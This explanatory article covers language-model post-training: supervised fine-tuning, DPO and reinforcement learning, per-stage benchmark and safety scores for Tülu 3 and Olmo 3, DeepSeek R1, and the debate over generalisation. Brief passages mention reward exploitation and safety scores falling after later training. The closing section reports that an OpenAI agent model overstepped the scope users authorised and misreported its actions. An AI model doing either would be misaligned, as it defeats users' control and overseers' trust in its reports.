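Learning to notice and correct errors can help an agent as much as learning to make fewer of them. If the agent corrects half of its errors before they do any damage, the effective error rate is 0.5% per step and 61% of the 100-step runs succeed. If it corrects nine out of ten, 90% succeed.

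An early mistake can make later ones more likely by putting the agent in a situation that no demonstration covers, such as a half-deleted folder. Researchers who study imitation learning call this compounding error.

Demonstrations can include recoveries from mistakes. Reasoning traces often contain a wrong turn and its correction, and Qi and colleagues wrote refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. But a writer or another model made those mistakes, and the model being trained may tend to make different ones. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including the mistakes it makes in them.

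### The two objectives

The supervised loss, −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), takes its responses from a dataset. Reinforcement learning takes them from the model and, in its standard form for language models, maximises

J = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over the responses that the model p generates. The reward r can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes moving away from the starting model p₀. Without some restraint, a model can exploit flaws in the reward, such as by writing ever longer answers if the reward model scores longer answers higher.

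The objective has an exact solution:

p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With a reward of 1 or 0, the ideal result of training is to multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If β is 0.25, that factor is about 55. A model that starts with a 20% chance of solving a problem would end at 93%. One that starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000 would end at only about 0.5%.

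A smaller β allows a bigger change in theory, but the model must produce a correct answer before training can reward it. Olmo 3's method generates a group of responses to each prompt and weights each response by its reward minus the group's average reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a group of eight with two correct answers averages 0.25, so the correct answers get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Apart from some corrections for stability, each token gets the same update as in supervised fine-tuning, multiplied by its response's weight. Training therefore makes the tokens of correct answers more probable and directly makes those of wrong answers less probable.

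If all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups would contain a correct answer. Training on example solutions can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, which is one of the best reasons to start with them.

The same difficulty arises in safety training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* describes a method that rewards refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. On difficult prompts, a model might always comply with the harmful request, leaving no safer response to reward. The researchers therefore add a safety prompt during training to bring out some refusals, and remove it for testing. The method tries random changes to the parameters instead of computing gradients, but it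 still needs some responses to be better than others.

Several developers have dropped the KL penalty from the formula. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped it for Olmo 3, because it restricts how far the model can change, and report that training remained stable. They still limit the size of each update by other means.

Generating the responses takes a lot of compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, 20 groups of machines generated responses averaging over 10,000 tokens each, while 8 groups did the training and spent three quarters of their time waiting.

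### Scores after each stage

Two model families from the Allen Institute for AI provide the clearest public record of what each stage adds. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores after each stage for models built on Llama 3.1, and Ettinger and colleagues do the same for Olmo 3. Each cell below gives the scores after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning (the final model), in that order. The safety score is an average of several tests, and higher is safer.

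| Model | IFEval | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 |
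| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 83.9 → 80.6 → 93.8 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.2 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 83.6 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model had reached at least 88% of its final IFEval score. The later stages made a much larger difference to AlpacaEval win rates. The smallest Tülu model reached only about a third of its final win rate after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added nearly all the rest. This fits the InstructGPT results, in which labellers preferred the demonstration-trained model to GPT-3 but liked the models with later training even more.

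Because these scores start after supervised fine-tuning, they don't show how much the demonstrations had changed the base model. Smaller experiments on the data mix come closer to measuring that. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the run with up to 100,000 demonstrations of following precise instructions added. The IFEval score rose from 35.7 to 70.4 without any preference training or reinforcement learning. Adding the same kind of demonstrations to a mix of ordinary short answers raised the score from 61.7 to 74.1. The demonstrations cover the same constraints that IFEval tests, so the test favours them.

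Reinforcement learning had the same advantage on IFEval, since its training prompts also included IFEval's constraints. But it also improved the Think models on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 30.0 after supervised fine-tuning, 28.3 after DPO and 41.6 after reinforcement learning. So demonstrations helped most with familiar constraints, while reinforcement learning with a checkable reward also helped with unfamiliar ones.

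In mathematics, how much the demonstrations contribute depends on what they show. The Think models learned from long reasoning traces, and after supervised fine-tuning their MATH scores were already close to the final ones. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model started from the supervised Think model, which scored 94.4, and dropped to 65.1 after training on a second set of demonstrations without traces. It had learned to answer briefly but had presumably kept most of its mathematical ability, and the later stages raised its score to 87.3.

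The difference is larger on the harder AIME 2025 problems. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 8.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 57.9 after DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think model of the same size scored 66.2 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Training on demonstrations of long reasoning thus led to a higher score than training on demonstrations of short answers followed by DPO and reinforcement learning, though the Think model also used far more text per answer.

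Safety scores, by contrast, were highest right after supervised fine-tuning in all three Tülu models, and the smallest model lost 7.6 points by the end of training. The larger Olmo Instruct model's safety score also fell. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, which tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models independently, likewise found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and Think branches. A plausible reason is that later stages reward help with mathematics, coding and chat, which makes the models less likely to refuse. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data has no separate category of safety prompts.

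The Think models fit that account less well, because their safety scores rose with reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.8 after 750 training steps and 83.6 after 2,300. Ettinger and colleagues continued the run to improve reasoning. Later training can evidently make a model safer or less safe even when it doesn't reward safety.

### With and without worked solutions

A developer can also apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, as described in its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*. It rewarded a large base model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required place, without giving it worked solutions. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the responses grew longer and the model began to revisit its own steps. But its reasoning was hard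 to read and sometimes switched between languages, and the reward for correct answers did not discourage either problem.

For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable solutions and then used reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, many of them correct answers from the partly trained model, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, almost nine points above R1-Zero, and wrote far more readable answers. The gain can't be credited to the initial solutions alone, because R1 received more of every kind of training. R1-Zero does show that a strong base model can learn to reason at length without demonstrations.

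Smaller models gained more from imitation. DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which then scored 47.0% on the same problems. Fine-tuning the same base model on R1's 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, gave a score of 72.6%. The examples contained solutions from the larger model that the smaller one would rarely have produced by itself. Misra and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model also ended up scoring far higher when it was trained on demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

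Skipping the demonstrations also leaves out their effect on safety. The Olmo 3 project released five 7-billion-parameter models that had only reinforcement learning after the base stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gives their rates of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench:

| Olmo 3 7B version | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on precise instructions | 10.3% |
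| Reinforcement learning on a mixture | 20.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 25.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 35.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on general chat | 55.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Instruct | 3.0% |

None of the five was nearly as safe as the model trained on demonstrations, and the one trained on general chat was less safe than the base model. Rewarding helpful answers does not train a model to refuse harmful requests. The differences between the five are harder to interpret, because a model that answers a harmful request with a piece of code or a failed attempt may count as safe.

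### The dispute over generalisation

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that a model learns different things from the same task under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They tested this by changing the rules of two tasks after training. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic on the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. In a navigation task, the model trained on compass directions such as "north" and was tested on relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the rule each time.

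The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters on demonstrations and then continued with either reinforcement learning or more supervised training. Each task had a text-only version and one with images. The scores below are for the unfamiliar rule, and the navigation scores count single steps.

| Task | At the start | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
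|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The result goes the same way in all four rows, which makes it hard to dismiss. But the model had learned to write compass words, which earned nothing when the rule called for "left" or "right", so the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably doesn't mean that it lost the ability to work out directions. On the card task, reinforcement learning added only about three points, and the model still failed most of the time. Reinforcement learning also let the model try again after feedback from a program that checked its answer, so the two conditions differed in more than the training objective.

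The model could fit the demonstrations without using the rule, because a king was worth 10 in every one of them. If a king had been worth 13 in half of them, the model would have had to use the rule to lower its loss, just as it has to use more than the word "kill" to recognize harmful requests when harmless ones also contain it. FLAN's demonstrations varied in this way, with instructions for dozens of tasks, and FLAN transferred to new tasks.

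Later work supports this explanation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested the card game again, along with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It attributes much of the failure to fixed prompts. Training with varied prompts helped supervised models handle new versions of the rules, and training on solutions that showed the reasoning helped them with harder puzzles. With both, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better in models that process images, and proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the supervised data. It also notes that smaller models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning.

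Chu and colleagues' title is therefore too general. Supervised fine-tuning on one unvarying rule teaches a model only that rule, and more of the same data makes this problem worse. Chu and colleagues also found that demonstrations were necessary in that setting, because supervised fine-tuning had to stabilise the format of the answers before reinforcement learning could improve them.

Reinforcement learning also used only one rule, so variety can't explain why it did less harm. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of forgetting, offers a reason. It argues that online reinforcement learning, which trains on responses the model is currently producing, preserves earlier abilities better because it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the dataset's responses, however different they are from its own.

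Suppose a task has two correct answers, A and B. The starting model gives A with probability 0.30, B with probability 0.01, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives A about 97% of the time, with a KL divergence from the starting model of −ln 0.31, or 1.17 nats. Training on a dataset in which every solution is B would also produce a perfect score, but the divergence would be −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats. Reinforcement learning leads towards the first result because most of the correct answers the model generates are A.

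If distance from the starting model causes forgetting, the choice of demonstrations should matter too. A developer could sample several answers from the model and fine-tune on the correct ones, as DeepSeek did in R1's second supervised stage. In the example, that dataset would consist mostly of A. Chandra and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the choice matters, since paraphrasing human solutions into a model's own style helped. Part of the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may therefore come from who wrote the responses.

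### Practice in 2026

Supervised fine-tuning still comes first in the open recipes, but the order of the later stages varies. Unlike Olmo 3, the open model Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO, and then a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Ettinger and colleagues have evidence for using DPO first. On ten benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, 72.7 with DPO added, and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning. Those figures come from single runs, and the gaps are small.

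Developers can also run reinforcement learning for longer. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the run for their largest Think model, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell by five points. They stopped the run before the gains had levelled off. Companies with the strongest models publish much less about their training stages, so the open recipes may not represent what those companies do.

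Extensive post-training doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect its instructions, as a recent case at OpenAI shows. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it work through obstacles.

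Either kind of training could in principle upset that balance. A reward for completing tasks might give too little weight to asking permission, and demonstrations might include too few examples of an agent stopping to ask. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, and no published analysis found so far traces the problem to instruction data.
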